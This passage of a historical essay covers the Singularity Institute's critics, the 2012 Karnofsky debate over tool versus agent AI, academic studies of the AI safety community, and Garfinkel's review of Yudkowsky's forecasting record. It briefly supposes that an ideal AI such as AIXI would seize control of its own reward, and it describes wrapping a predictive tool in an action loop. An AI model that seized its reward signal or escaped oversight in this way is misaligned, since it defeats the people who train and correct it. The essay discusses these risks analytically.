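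His two 90% figures were intuitions, as he more or less admitted, but he had better evidence for his complaints about the Institute. It had few notable achievements or endorsements, and no clear measures of success. Its supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, which let them blame disagreement on other people's failings instead of improving their arguments. It had also lost $118,803 to theft, or 22% of a year's budget. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation, but he and the Institute's leading figures rejected this argument.

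### The Institute's replies

Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed that most of the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had never clearly answered. As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. He posted a long list of improvements since September 2011. The Institute now had a strategic plan and a list of its research problems, and three or four people regularly checked its bank accounts. When somebody suggested these changes had required more money, Muehlhauser replied that many had cost very little and came straight out of *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He thought some would have cost less than the Institute had spent on Goertzel's AGI research. When he telephoned the Institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

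He answered in full in July, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). He agreed that Friendly AI was extremely hard and gave further reasons, including that nobody might be clever enough to build one. But he argued that if a careless AGI was almost certain to kill everyone, even a small chance of success was better than none. That argument works only if there is no safer alternative, so it depended heavily on whether tools were one.

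Yudkowsky argued in June that builders of either tool AI or agent AI would need people who could predict a program's behavior from its mathematics. For example, someone who understands the equations for AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal AI, can tell that it would try to seize control of its own reward. This shows that a tool also needs expert scrutiny, but not that it is as dangerous as an agent.

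Tallinn had made a stronger objection in his emails to Karnofsky in 2011. Karnofsky had sketched a tool in two lines of code, one to predict the result of an action and one to print the prediction. Tallinn pointed out that somebody could connect it to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the next action and then carried that action out. Karnofsky replied that nobody had much reason to connect Google Maps to a car.

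Events have supported parts of both views. The language models of the early 2020s at first resembled Karnofsky's sketch, predicting and printing text. In March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, a programmer published Auto-GPT, which repeatedly asked the model for the next step toward a goal and carried it out. AI companies have since made agents one of their main products. So programmers could separate advice from action, as Karnofsky had said, but many people did not want to. He had considered that builders might choose agents to gain power, and replied that such people would not bother with Friendliness theory either, so the remedy was security to stop them.

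LessWrong users did not punish Karnofsky for his criticism. A commenter on another critical post, *Self-skepticism*, wrote that Karnofsky's post was then the most upvoted in the site's history. The German reader had also received hundreds of comments, though some were impatient. Users could evidently respect a critic, especially one who had read the Sequences, but the votes do not show how many people changed their minds.

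### Karnofsky changes his mind

In a conversation with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky in January 2014, Karnofsky said he was interested in global catastrophes in general and resisted treating extinction as a separate cause (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014). By September 2016 he had publicly changed his view of AI. He said he had assumed AI experts had good but unwritten reasons for not worrying, and that the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. As he got to know the field better, he found no such reasons and concluded that no existing discipline had the relevant expertise.

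This partly vindicated the Institute, since Karnofsky had counted the silence of qualified people against it, but it did not show that the Institute had the missing expertise. Open Philanthropy, the funder he then led, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. The following year it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had praised a new MIRI paper on how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Karnofsky had asked for this kind of outside evidence in 2011. In 2025 he joined Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, had helped found.

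### Scholars study the community

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. He found that both divided a corrupt present from a perfect future in which people would receive new, better bodies. He also spent time among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, and argued that such promises helped their research win prestige and money. His method can show why a story appeals to people, but not whether it is false. It also fits the optimists better than Yudkowsky, who came to expect that the new world would probably contain no people.

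In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions of the much larger AI safety community of the 2020s. They argued that these activities reinforce one another, because the same network recruits people, tells them which problems matter and pays them to work on those problems. A study of this kind can reveal how a group might come to overlook objections. But other fields, such as cancer research, also recruit students and award prizes, so finding a mistake still requires examining the arguments.

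In the same issue of the journal *First Monday*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the history of seven movements they called the "TESCREAL bundle": transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They followed the people and ideas these movements share back to twentieth-century eugenics, and argued that promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both serve to justify the pursuit of AGI, which they said harms people now.

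The path from the Extropians' list to LessWrong shows that the shared history is real. But in 2023 the bioethicist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh objected that the TESCREAL label makes a conspiracy out of groups that disagree, and leaves out left-wing transhumanists. The label covers both Goertzel and the people who hoped his project would fail. An idea's origins also don't settle whether it is true, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to fear extinction after long careers in mainstream AI research. Gebru and Torres argue more directly about safety that engineers cannot properly test a system meant to do everything, so they should build systems with a defined purpose. Karnofsky had recommended something similar in 2012.

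### Garfinkel and the forecasting record

People who cannot judge an argument can at least look at how often its author has been right. In June 2022, a few months after Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to die, the researcher Ben Garfinkel checked Yudkowsky's past predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought the arguments deserved attention, but that people should not trust Yudkowsky's estimates more than those of any other clever person who had spent a long time on the subject.

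Besides the failed nanotechnology forecast of 1999, Garfinkel cited a 2001 prediction that the Institute's own team would build a transhuman AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. The Institute had also announced a programming language called Flare, with the slogan "Earth Needs Flare", and later abandoned it. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had thought it at least plausible that an AI with nanotechnology could multiply economic output by 10<sup>20</sup> in little more than a week. Garfinkel also listed arguments he thought Yudkowsky had overrated, and said Yudkowsky had never publicly reckoned with this record.

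Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would make the record look better. Critics replied that such a list cannot support advice about whom to trust, since six bad forecasts would be a terrible record out of eight but might be a very good one out of sixty. They also argued that anyone who makes bold claims about a new subject will have a mixed record, while cautious people avoid errors by predicting little. Garfinkel later agreed that he should have explained how he chose the examples and either defended his conclusion about deference or dropped it. He still thought the examples showed a tendency toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

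These examples show that Yudkowsky could be very confident and wrong about the most important questions in his work, but they don't show how often this happened. A defender could also pick examples that favor him. In a forecast published in February 2022, Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave it 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. A fair comparison would collect every forecast by Yudkowsky and his critics before checking any results, then score them all by the same rule.
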